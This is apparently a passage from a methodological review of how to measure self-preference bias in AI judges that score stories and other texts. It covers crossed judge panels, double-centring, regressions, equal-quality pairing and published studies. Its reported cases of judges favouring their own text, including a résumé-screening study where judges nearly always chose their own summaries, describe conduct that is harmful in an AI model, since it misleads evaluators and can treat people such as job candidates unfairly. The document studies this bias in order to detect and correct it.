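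The researchers applied this to 5,364 answers written and judged by the same nine models. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the effects were around 0.02. That was about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could change which one ranked higher.

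Unreliable human scores distort this estimate as well. Let $\Delta$ be the real difference in quality between the judge's texts and the others', and let $r$ be the reliability of the human scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between texts. A standard result about regression with a noisy predictor gives:

$$\text{estimated } \gamma \approx \gamma + \beta\,(1-r)\,\Delta$$

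If the scores are perfectly reliable, $r$ is 1 and the last term is zero. Otherwise, part of the judge's real superiority counts as self-preference. If the 0.28 is roughly the reliability of one rater, averaging three raters gives a reliability of about 0.54, so the estimate could include nearly half of any quality difference.

*Play Favorites* acknowledges that variation among human raters can inflate its estimates. Removing the two weakest writers, which narrows the differences in quality, shrank every judge's estimate a little, as we would expect from this formula. But the estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed clearly above zero, and the results were similar when scores from other AI judges replaced the human ones.

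### Perfect scores for every AI story

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of human readers and a judge on fiction. The study used 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts, a collection from a Reddit forum. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the AI stories from 20 prompts each. The 115 volunteer readers supplied 441 sets of ratings, an average of 2.21 per story. The judge, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, scored each quality in a separate request so that its score for fluency, say, wouldn't influence its score for originality.

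The table gives average scores out of 5. The last column subtracts the readers' AI-minus-human gap from the judge's, so a positive number means the judge leaned further towards AI stories than the readers did.

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories | Judge's extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 | +0.32 |
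| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 | +0.23 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | −0.23 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 | +0.38 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 | +0.45 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 | +0.55 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 | +0.27 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | +0.26 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 | +0.45 |
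| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 | +0.17 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | −0.01 |

The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, prefers machine text on nine of the eleven qualities. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but the judge wrote none of the stories.

Creativity, the quality in the paper's title, is an exception. The judge was 1.74 points more generous than readers to human stories and 1.73 points more generous to AI stories, so relative to readers it was lenient but showed no preference. The researchers point out that the gap between scores for human and AI stories was statistically significant for the judge and not for readers. However, the gaps were almost the same size (0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for readers), and the judge's was significant because its scores hardly varied.

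The scale's upper limit makes even this result hard to interpret. The judge gave the human stories 4.90 for creativity and the AI stories 5, the maximum, so a much stronger preference for AI stories would have produced the same numbers. The judge also gave every AI story a perfect score on effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality and value. Even if Llama, the judge, had written some of the stories, those scores could not have shown a preference for its own stories over GPT-5.2's. Asking the judge to choose between two stories at a time would avoid the problem.

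Other features of the design weaken the comparison. The human and AI stories answered different prompts, so some of the difference may come from the prompts. Most of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and the site offered every story in Italian as well as English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read one in Italian was reading partly machine-written prose. That could have hidden a real difference between the two sets.

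The judge was also poor at telling human stories apart. The rank correlation between its scores and the readers' on these stories was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. With about two readers per story, even a good judge's correlation would have been well below 1.

### Forum votes and presumed winners

To save money, researchers often reuse preferences that people have already expressed online. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) built a test from the same Reddit forum, where users post stories in reply to a prompt and other users vote for the ones they like. In each of the test's 2,480 pairs, the "better" story is the one with more votes. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and models that the researchers trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. The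 test remains in use, and *EnGRICH* (2026) ran it with each pair in both orders in October 2026.

People wrote all the stories in *LitBench*, so the 73% doesn't measure self-preference. It also doesn't mean that Claude was wrong 27% of the time. If the votes identified the story most readers would prefer in 80% of pairs, a judge that was right 88% of the time would agree with the votes 73% of the time.

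A vote means that somebody came across a story and liked it enough to click. Early stories have longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the winner appeared later than the loser. They dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with similar totals. They also balanced the lengths, because the winner was the longer story in 65% of pairs. A model they trained without the timing rule scored only 65% on the test, and one trained without the length balancing mostly chose the longer story.

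No filter can remove the forum's tastes from the votes. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that winners often had a twist or a clever joke. An author's reputation can also attract votes, since usernames are visible. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) noted in an earlier version of *LitBench* that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A forum vote is therefore a reasonable label for what this community enjoys, but a weaker one for literary quality.

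Accuracy on these labels also doesn't carry over reliably to other writing. Fein and colleagues tested their best vote-trained model on five of other researchers' sets of writing preferences, mostly about AI text and edited drafts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, where chance is 50%, and 67% on the fifth. They also had 46 people compare new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The readers preferred the story the trained model chose about 56% of the time, and according to the 2025 version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted their choices no better than chance. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a judge that scores 73% on human stories will do as well on AI stories.

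The *StoryAlign* test does include AI stories. Xia and colleagues found that existing judges were much less accurate when a person had written the preferred story. One scoring method picked the preferred story 94% of the time when AI models had written all the candidates, but only 54% of the time when the preferred story was human. The gap suggests a strong preference for machine text, though the way the researchers made the labels could explain part of it.

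For the sets with a human story, the researchers presumed that this story was the best of the four and asked annotators to confirm it. They dropped the 91 of 600 sets that annotators marked "unsure", leaving 509. They report no set in which an annotator preferred an AI story, which is surprising because Tutone and colleagues' readers rated human stories from the same source slightly below AI ones on ten of eleven qualities. In 394 of the 624 AI-only sets, four AI judges ranked the stories and people then checked the ranking. If the people couldn't decide, the AI ranking stood. An AI scoring method will naturally do well on labels that other AI judges helped to produce, and badly on labels that assume people write better.

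Scores from professional readers are an alternative to votes. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of texts from an existing collection. For that collection, 11 professional evaluators scored texts on creativity, style and emotional resonance after eight hours of training. More than 20 models wrote the texts, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and the two texts in each pair are of similar length. Such labels could be used to test for self-preference if enough of the pairs include the judge's own work.

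### Which readers to ask

The result can depend on which readers are chosen. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also found the split between trained and lay readers described earlier. Their trained readers chose the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases, but chose the AI excerpt in 62% after the AI had trained on an author's complete works. Lay readers preferred the AI excerpt both before and after that training.

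The groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers mostly wrote about flow, clarity and ease of reading. The trained readers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular images, and how these served the meaning. The disagreement therefore isn't just due to lay readers paying less attention. Marco and colleagues list earlier studies in which lay readers also favoured AI writing, in one case over canonical poets, while literary experts favoured professional authors.

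Suppose, for example, that a judge chooses its own story in 62 of 100 pairs, while lay readers prefer the judge's story in 70 and experts prefer it in 30.

| Whose choices | Judge agrees when readers chose its story | Judge agrees when readers chose the rival's | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | 56 of 70 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0 points |
| Experts | 24 of 30 (80%) | 32 of 70 (46%) | 34 points |

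The judge casts the same 62 votes for its own writing in both rows, but those votes show no bias when compared with lay readers' choices and heavy bias when compared with experts' choices.

A leaderboard of popular fiction should use lay readers of that genre, while a literary magazine that uses a judge to sort submissions should use its editors. The experimenter should choose the group before seeing any results, since otherwise it's easy to pick the readers who give the more interesting answer. Experts who also write should not judge their own work, a rule Chakrabarty and Dhillon followed.

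Part of the difference between two groups may also come from label error. Chakrabarty and colleagues report agreement of 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. If choices are roughly evenly split, this means a single trained reader matches the majority of trained readers about 82% of the time, and a single general reader matches the majority of general readers about 64% of the time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used three experts and five lay readers per pair. At these rates, the majority vote of three experts would match their group's overall majority about 91% of the time, but the majority vote of five lay readers would match theirs only about 75% of the time.

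Labels with that 75% accuracy produced 19 points of false bias in the earlier example. A judge could therefore look more biased when compared with lay readers than with experts simply because the lay labels are less reliable. An experimenter should correct each group's estimate using that group's own error rate before attributing the difference to taste. Lay readers cost less per verdict, but it would take about 25 of them per pair to match the three experts here.

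## Comparing the judge with other AI judges

Few projects can pay 25 readers for every pair of stories, but a panel of AI judges can easily read them all. In a crossed panel, every judge rates the texts of every writer-model, and usually the same models do both jobs. For each text, the experimenter checks whether the model that wrote it rates it higher than the other judges do. The text's quality contributes to every judge's score, so it cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one score from another.

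### Three judges, three writers

Suppose models A, B and C each write stories and score everyone's, with these average scores out of ten.

| Judge | A's stories | B's stories | C's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 7.5 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| C | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

These numbers are constructed from fixed rules, so we know what a good method should find. The stories deserve 7, 6 and 5. Judge B scores half a point higher than judge A, and judge C scores half a point lower. Each judge then adds 0.4 to its own stories.

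The raw self-gaps are +1.9 for A, +0.4 for B and −1.1 for C. These gaps mostly reflect how well each judge writes. B's figure is correct only because B's stories happen to be of average quality.

Comparing scores within a column removes the effect of story quality, because the judges are all scoring the same stories. A gives its own stories 7.4 and the other judges give them 7.0 on average, a difference of +0.4. The same calculation gives +1.15 for B and −0.35 for C. But differences in severity between judges distort these results. B appears to favor its own stories because it scores all stories generously, and C appears to underrate its own because it scores all stories harshly.

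To remove severity as well, we can compare two judges on stories by a third writer. Judge B gives C's stories 5.5 and judge A gives them 5.0, so B is half a point more generous than A. Judge A gives B's stories 6.0, so we would expect judge B to give them 6.5. It gives them 6.9, which is 0.4 more than expected. The same reasoning gives 0.4 for A and for C.

Double-centring does this for the whole table at once. From each judge's score for itself, subtract its row average and its column average, then add back the average of the whole table. For judge B:

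$$6.9 - 6.63 - 6.13 + 6.13 = 0.27$$

A and C also come out at 0.27. This is less than 0.4 because the bonus raised the averages we subtracted. With *n* judges, multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1) corrects for that. Here the factor is 3/2, which recovers 0.4 for every judge.

The raw self-gaps and the column differences also average exactly 0.4 across the three judges, because differences in quality and severity cancel out when averaged over a complete panel. Uncorrected figures can therefore show whether the judges favour themselves on average, but not which of them do.

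Double-centring has a weakness of its own when the bonuses differ. If A added 1.2 to its own stories and the others added nothing, it would report 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is still right, but some of A's favour has spread to the innocent judges. In general, for a judge with bonus $b_j$ in a panel whose average bonus is $\bar b$, the method reports:

$$\frac{(n-2)\,b_j + \bar b}{n-1}$$

With eight judges the distortion is small. With three, each estimate moves halfway towards the average.

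### The equivalent regression

A regression can do the same job and correct this weakness:

$$S_{jwp} = a_j + t_{wp} + s \cdot \text{own}_{jw} + e_{jwp}$$

Severity, "own" and the error term mean the same as in the earlier equations. The new parts are $t_{wp}$, a separate term for each story, and $s$, the average self-bonus. In a complete table, $s$ equals the average of the double-centred results after rescaling. The regression also works when some scores are missing or some writers never judge.

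Replacing $s$ with a separate $s_j$ for each judge recovers unequal bonuses correctly, but this requires at least three judges. With two, the data determine only the sum of their bonuses, because there is no neutral judge to compare each of them against.

The regression doesn't use a measured quality score, so it avoids the problem that unreliable human ratings cause. Each story's term, $t_{wp}$, takes whatever value best fits the panel's scores. But it then contains everything the judges agree about, including their shared mistakes.

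Chae and colleagues used a regression of this kind in their blind test with story ingredients. It showed a self-effect of 0.18 points until they dropped two judges whose scores hardly varied. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* offers open-source software for estimating model quality and judge bias together.

### A judge that gives almost everyone a nine

Lech Mazur's public story benchmark uses a large panel of this type. Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Creative Story-Writing Benchmark* reproduces Mazur's description as it stood in March 2025. Each of 34 models wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words, and every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a setting. Six judges scored every story on 16 questions. The judges were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which also wrote stories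 for the benchmark.

Mazur published the judge-by-writer averages as a coloured chart and concluded that the judges "do not disproportionately overrate their own stories". The published rankings give each writer's average both with and without Llama 3.1 405B on the panel, so we can check that one judge. Llama's score for each writer must have been six times the six-judge average minus five times the five-judge average.

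| Writer | Average from the other five judges | Llama 3.1 405B's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.36 | 9.44 | +1.08 |
| o3-mini | 6.38 | 9.50 | +3.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 6.34 | 8.50 | +2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.18 | 8.70 | +2.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.41 | 8.65 | +3.24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.32 | 8.38 | +3.06 |

Llama scored its own stories 2.52 points higher than the other judges did. It also scored the other 33 writers 1.73 points higher on average, so only the remaining 0.79 points looks like self-preference.

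Even the 0.79 is misleading, because Llama didn't overrate all writers equally. Its averages all lie between about 8.4 and 9.7, so it overrated weak writers far more than strong ones. Its own stories were among the weakest. Across the other 33 writers, Llama's score rose by only about 0.29 points for each extra point from the other judges. A straight line through those 33 writers predicts a score of 8.70 for Llama's own stories, which is exactly what it gave them, so the apparent bonus disappears.

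This supports Mazur's conclusion for one judge, though not very precisely. Individual writers typically fall about a quarter of a point from the line, so a self-preference bonus of that size could easily go undetected. A crossed panel should also include other writers about as strong as the judge under test, because without the other weak writers, Llama's compressed scale would have looked like self-preference.

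Mazur's benchmark has since changed. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, the last version with scores out of ten appeared on August 8, 2025, with 50 writers and seven judges. Later versions have judges compare stories in pairs. That removes the problem of severity, but Mazur's 2025 statement about self-rating was about different judges doing a different task, so it needs checking again.

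### Panels that choose between two texts

A judge's severity doesn't affect its choice between two texts, which makes the analysis simpler. The family-preference experiment by Awuni and colleagues shows this. They used models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and 194 general prompts, not specifically about fiction. For each prompt, a judge from each family compared texts from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If a judge changed its choice when the order changed, each text received half a win.

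For every judge, the researchers calculated the share of wins it gave to each family. The obvious statistic is row-wise. It takes the share a judge gives its own family and subtracts the average share it gives the other three. The corrected statistic is column-wise: it takes the same family's texts and subtracts the average share that the other three judges give them. (The row-wise figures for Llama and Gemma below follow from the published shares.)

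| Family | Share from its own judge | Average share from other judges | Row-wise result | Column-wise result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

The row-wise statistic mostly measures writing ability, since its results have a correlation of 0.95 with how well the families write. It makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, even though Yi's judge gave its family as much extra support as Qwen's did. Yi's texts were weaker, so this support only brought them up to about half the wins.

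Column-wise comparison works here because every judge gives out the same total number of wins, whereas in the worked example it failed because the judges differed in severity. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* also compares pairwise choices column-wise. Its negative result for a Qwen judge suggests that a model family's lift in one experiment may not carry over to another task.

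The size of the lift also depends on which judges are on the panel. The lift averaged 6.7 points across the four families, but 3.7 when Awuni and colleagues left out the Qwen judge. Position bias probably hides some of the effect, because the judges changed their choice when the order changed in 55.4% of cases, and each of those cases counts as a tie.

Awuni and colleagues also used human judgments to test whether quality could explain the family effect. Two annotators agreed on the verdict for 266 of 400 pairs. When the researchers added these verdicts to a regression that predicts a judge's support for a text, the same-family coefficient changed little, from 0.370 to 0.382 on a log-odds scale.

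This check is weaker than it looks because every text in the panel, good or bad, had one judge from its own family and three from other families. Family match was therefore unrelated to quality by design, so adding a measure of quality could hardly have changed the coefficient. The check also doesn't show whether people would agree with the extra support that judges gave to texts from their own family. A more useful test would take the pairs in which people preferred another family's text to one from the judge's own family, and see whether that judge made more mistakes on them than the other judges did.

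The researchers had more success with a measure of predictability. They calculated the probability each judge assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in the first 400 characters of each text. A typical token had a probability of about 50% when the text came from the judge's own family and about 25% when it didn't. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The 61% can't be taken as the share of family preference that familiarity causes, because judges may favour text for its familiarity, or some other feature may make a text both predictable and attractive to them.

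### Panels that rank everything

The clearest use of a crossed panel to measure self-preference proper is the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, in which eight models ranked one another's answers blind. Their main measure holds the answer fixed:

extra places = average place from the other seven judges − place from the answer's own author

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, the author has ranked it two places higher than they did. No judge can be harsher overall than another when ranking, because each must use every place once.

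All eight judges favoured their own answers, giving them an average of 1.22 extra places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The researchers repeated the test for 200 of the 620 questions with the true author's name on every answer.

| Judge | Average place of its answers | Extra places, all questions | Extra places, 200 blind | Same 200, with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
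| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 2.26 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Showing the names reduced average self-preference by 0.094 places, or about 8%. The judges favoured their own answers even without names. After correction for testing eight judges, only the change for Claude Opus was statistically significant. Since the labels were true and named every model, the small reduction could come from judges being more reluctant to favour their own answers or from the reputations of the other models.

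The rank measure has two quirks that would also affect a test with stories. One is that a judge can't rank its own answers higher than first place, which matters most for Claude Opus. The other judges placed its answers at about 2.01 on average, so Claude Opus could rank them at most 1.01 places higher, and it ranked them 0.97 places higher. Its true preference for its own answers may be as strong as that of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers had more room to rise.

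The measure also slightly exaggerates how far judges move their own answers. Based on win rates, the eight judges place their own answers 3.43rd on average, compared with 4.5th for a panel with no self-preference, a gain of 1.07 places. The measure's figure is 0.15 places higher because each judge that promotes its own answer also pushes the other judges' answers down.

Ansari and colleagues showed in a second experiment how quality cancels out. The same models acted as doctors in 200 simulated consultations, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. As the conversations got longer, Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first place to last, and the share of rivals that it ranked below itself fell from 73% to 30%. It still gave itself between 0.38 and 0.62 extra places at every length. An experimenter looking only at the share of rivals ranked below it would have wrongly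 concluded that its self-preference had vanished.

The researchers had not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgments, so the figure of 1.22 places measures only how far each judge departs from the other judges. Some of those departures could be correct.

### Using other models as the answer key

A cheaper design has a few strong models supply a reference verdict, and then tests other judges against it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call the result the DBG score, for the difference between a biased judge and a gold judge. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who tested judges on maths.) The calculation is simple:

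DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold panel's win rate for the same answers

Their gold panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 decided each pair by majority vote. The models under test came from other families, so no gold judge was evaluating a model from its own family. The tasks were general instructions, factual questions and translation, with 500 examples of each.

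A match between two large models, with general instructions, shows what the gold panel adds.

| Who judged | Qwen2.5-72B wins | Llama-3.1-70B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Gold panel | 54.5% | 45.5% |

Qwen and Llama disagree by 2.3 points, and without a third party we can't tell which judge is responsible. Compared with the gold panel, Qwen undervalues its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overvalues its own by 4.5. With 500 instructions, differences this small could be due to chance, but the example shows that a judge can choose its own answers more than half the time and still undervalue them.

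Chen, Wang and colleagues report that small models favour themselves much more than large ones. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. Guessing could explain most of this difference. Suppose the gold panel gave a tiny model 8% of the wins. If that model chose at random, it would give itself 50%, and its DBG score would be 42 points even though it didn't favour itself. The score is safer to use when the judges are about equally competent or the two sets of texts are about equally good.

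The reference verdicts also need checking. The gold panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 instructions. The panel gave the stronger model 66% of the wins and the humans gave it 63%, so they would agree 54% of the time by chance. An agreement of 74% is useful but moderate. The choice was also between a large Llama model and a small one, which should be easier than choosing between two good stories.

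*Play Favorites* takes more care to keep its measure of quality independent. When it replaces the human scores in its regression with AI scores, it removes one model family's texts at a time and uses the average score from that family's judges as the measure of quality for the remaining texts. For example, the GPT judges can supply the quality scores for a test of whether Claude favours Claude, because no GPT texts remain in the comparison.

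That regression has a separate slope for each judge, so unlike double-centring, it can also handle a judge like Mazur's Llama, which gives weak and strong writers similar scores.

Studies of fiction judges would also benefit from analyzing each criterion separately. Llama 3 8B's negative result came largely from faithfulness, which is whether a text stays true to the material in the prompt. Human raters saw little difference between the models on that criterion, but the Llama judges marked their own texts down. Averaging several criteria would have made it look as if they underrated their own texts in general. A story judge could overrate the originality of its own stories and underrate their plots, and these biases might cancel out in a single overall score.

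### Where a panel goes wrong

A crossed panel can't detect a taste that all its judges share. Suppose readers would give A's ornate stories 5 and C's plain stories 7, the reverse of how the three judges rate them. The table of scores would be the same, so the analysis would still find a self-bonus of 0.4 for each judge and wouldn't show that the panel had ranked the writers in the wrong order.

A whole panel of AI judges could share a preference for AI stories like the one found in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. Agreement among the judges would not rule this out, since a shared error also produces agreement. Mazur found that the six judges' scores were highly correlated and took this as a sign that they were measuring something real, but acknowledged that only human validation could confirm the ratings.

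Related models cause a different error. Suppose A and B come from the same family, and each adds 0.4 to the other's stories as well as to its own, while judge C adds 0.4 only to its own. Double-centring then gives a self-bonus of 0.13 for both A and B, and 0.53 for C. All three have the same true self-bonus, but C looks four times as biased as A or B because it has no relative on the panel. Using judges from many unrelated families reduces the problem, as does adding a separate family term to the regression.

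The medical panel's figure of 1.22 compares each author with seven other judges, one of them a relative. Its family figure of 1.27 compares a family's two judges with the six unrelated ones. If both averages weight the judges equally, we can combine them to separate the author from its relative. Let $x$ be the author's extra places compared with the six unrelated judges, and $y$ the relative's:

$$\frac{x+y}{2} = 1.27 \qquad\qquad x - \frac{y}{7} = 1.22$$

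The solution is about 1.39 places for the author and 1.16 for its sibling model, so the sibling shared most of what looked like a judge's preference for its own answers. Only about 0.23 places were specific to the author.

Even that remainder may reflect taste. If the terse judge described earlier were the only one on a panel with its taste, it would show a clear self-bonus. Without another terse writer on the panel, we couldn't tell from the scores whether it would have scored somebody else's terse story just as highly.

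## Testing on pairs of equal quality

A crossed panel estimates quality and then subtracts it. An experimenter can also control for quality when selecting stories, by pairing a judge's story with an equally good one by a rival. An impartial judge should then choose its own story about half the time.

The two stories in each pair don't have to be exactly equal in quality. Suppose the judge's story is slightly better in 50 pairs and slightly worse, by similar margins, in another 50. An impartial judge will still choose its own story in about 50 of the 100 pairs. The test becomes misleading when the judge's stories are usually a little better, or usually a little worse, than the rival stories.

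### Where equal pairs come from

The most direct method is to ask human readers to compare pairs and keep the ones they call a tie. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that roughly 30 to 40% of votes in three public collections of chatbot comparisons were ties. But the ties depended more on the question than on the models, and evenly matched models hardly tied more often than mismatched ones. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but less likely than usual on the most subjective ones.

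A tie can still mean that two answers were equally good, as two correct answers to an easy factual question usually are. But fiction prompts are more subjective, so ties will be rarer, and some will come from readers who didn't care enough to choose.

Existing collections of writing preferences also tend to discard close pairs. For example, WritingPreferenceBench, the source of the professionally scored pairs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3. This filter is sensible for testing a judge's accuracy, but it removes the pairs an equal-quality test needs. New collections should keep those pairs and record whether readers were indifferent or divided, because a judge's taste can affect its choice much more when readers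 strongly disagree than when nobody feels strongly about either text.

A cheaper method is to have outside AI judges score every text, then pair texts with nearly equal scores. Yang and colleagues built their test this way. Another option is to have different models write up the same content, which works well for documents with a factual core.

### The same résumé, summarised by different models

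In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang started with 2,245 résumés written by people before AI writing tools were common. They removed the summary paragraph from each résumé and had several models write a new one from the remaining sections. They asked for 32 to 84 words, the range covering the middle half of the human summaries by length. A judge then saw two summaries of the same candidate, in random order and without labels, and chose the stronger.

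The table shows how much more often each judge chose its own summary than the alternative, in percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 97.6 means it chose its own summary 98.8% of the time.

| Judge | Alternative written by | Raw gap | Gap after text controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | People | +97.6 | +81.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | People | +96.3 | +78.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | People | +95.5 | +71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | +68.5 | +15.5 |
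| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +27.7 | +12.0 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | +45.0 | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39.1 | −17.9 |

The huge gaps all come from comparisons with human writing, where a judge that favored any model's prose, not just its own, would produce the same result. When judges compare their own writing with another model's, the gaps are much smaller and sometimes reversed.

Holding the facts constant didn't make the summaries equally good, so Xu and colleagues' regression also adjusts for features such as length, long words, emotional tone, pronoun use, and overlap with the rest of the résumé. These features stand in for quality, but many are also matters of style. With these controls, GPT-4o's gap over Llama falls from 45.0 to 4.9. This may be because GPT-4o writes better summaries, or because it favors the features its summaries happen to have.

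A check with human annotators was too small to settle this. It covered six comparisons, each with 30 pairs and three annotators. All three AI judges often chose their own summary even when the annotators preferred the human-written one. When the comparison was between two models' summaries, no effect was statistically significant. For Llama against GPT-4o, the estimate was 13 points in Llama's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to +47.

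The most useful result for a designer is that GPT-4o's apparent preference reversed when the researchers changed how they made the texts. In a second version, each model revised the human summary instead of writing a new one. The judges still strongly preferred their own revisions to the human originals, but GPT-4o's raw gap over Llama went from +45 to about −49, even though the judge, the rival and the candidates were the same. The result of an equal-content test may therefore not hold for texts produced in another way.

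A fiction version could give every model the same scene outline, written by someone outside the test, and ask for 500 words of prose. That would stop a model from winning because it thought of a better plot, but it wouldn't make the stories equal in quality. Wording is a large part of what readers judge in a story, unlike in a résumé summary, where it is secondary to the facts. The experimenter would still need a way to measure the quality of the prose.

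### Matching by score, step by step

Yang and colleagues' procedure needs no human labels, apart from a separate check. It works like this:

1. Twenty models each answer the same 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions for testing chatbots.
2. Two outside scorers, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate all 2,000 answers for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The scale runs from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. An answer's final score is the average of the two scorers' ratings.
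3. Two answers to the same prompt count as equal if their final scores are within 0.25 points.
4. Each model, now acting as judge, compares its own answer with every equal answer by another model, once in each order. The own-choice rate is the share of pairs in which it chooses its own answer both times.
5. The judge also compares pairs of other models' answers. These must score within 0.25 points of each other and of the judge's own answer. The researchers designate one answer in each pair as the target, and the baseline is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the target both times.
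6. The bias score is the own-choice rate minus the baseline.

In one matched pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking answered a question about cleaning a showerhead. Both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375, respectively.

The researchers also checked whether each judge could recognise a large difference in quality. They gave it 100 pairs of answers with scores at least 2.5 points apart. To pass, it had to choose the higher-scoring one at least 80% of the time. Thirteen of the twenty models passed. The table shows seven of the twenty. Some differences in the table are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

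| Judge | Own-choice rate | Baseline | Bias score | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

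LongCat and Claude had the scores at the two extremes. In the researchers' tests, 17 of the 20 scores differed significantly from zero, eight positive and nine negative. LongCat was also the best of the 20 judges on the clear pairs, so good judgment didn't guarantee impartiality.

Scoring the 2,000 answers cost $77.81. Yang and colleagues estimate that human ratings would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, assuming three annotators per answer, two to three minutes per rating, and $25 an hour. The $77.81 excludes the judges' comparisons, which number about 83,000 going by the published pair counts and would add to the cost of any version of the test. Human ratings would cost considerably more for stories, because reading and rating a 2,000-word story takes longer than three minutes.

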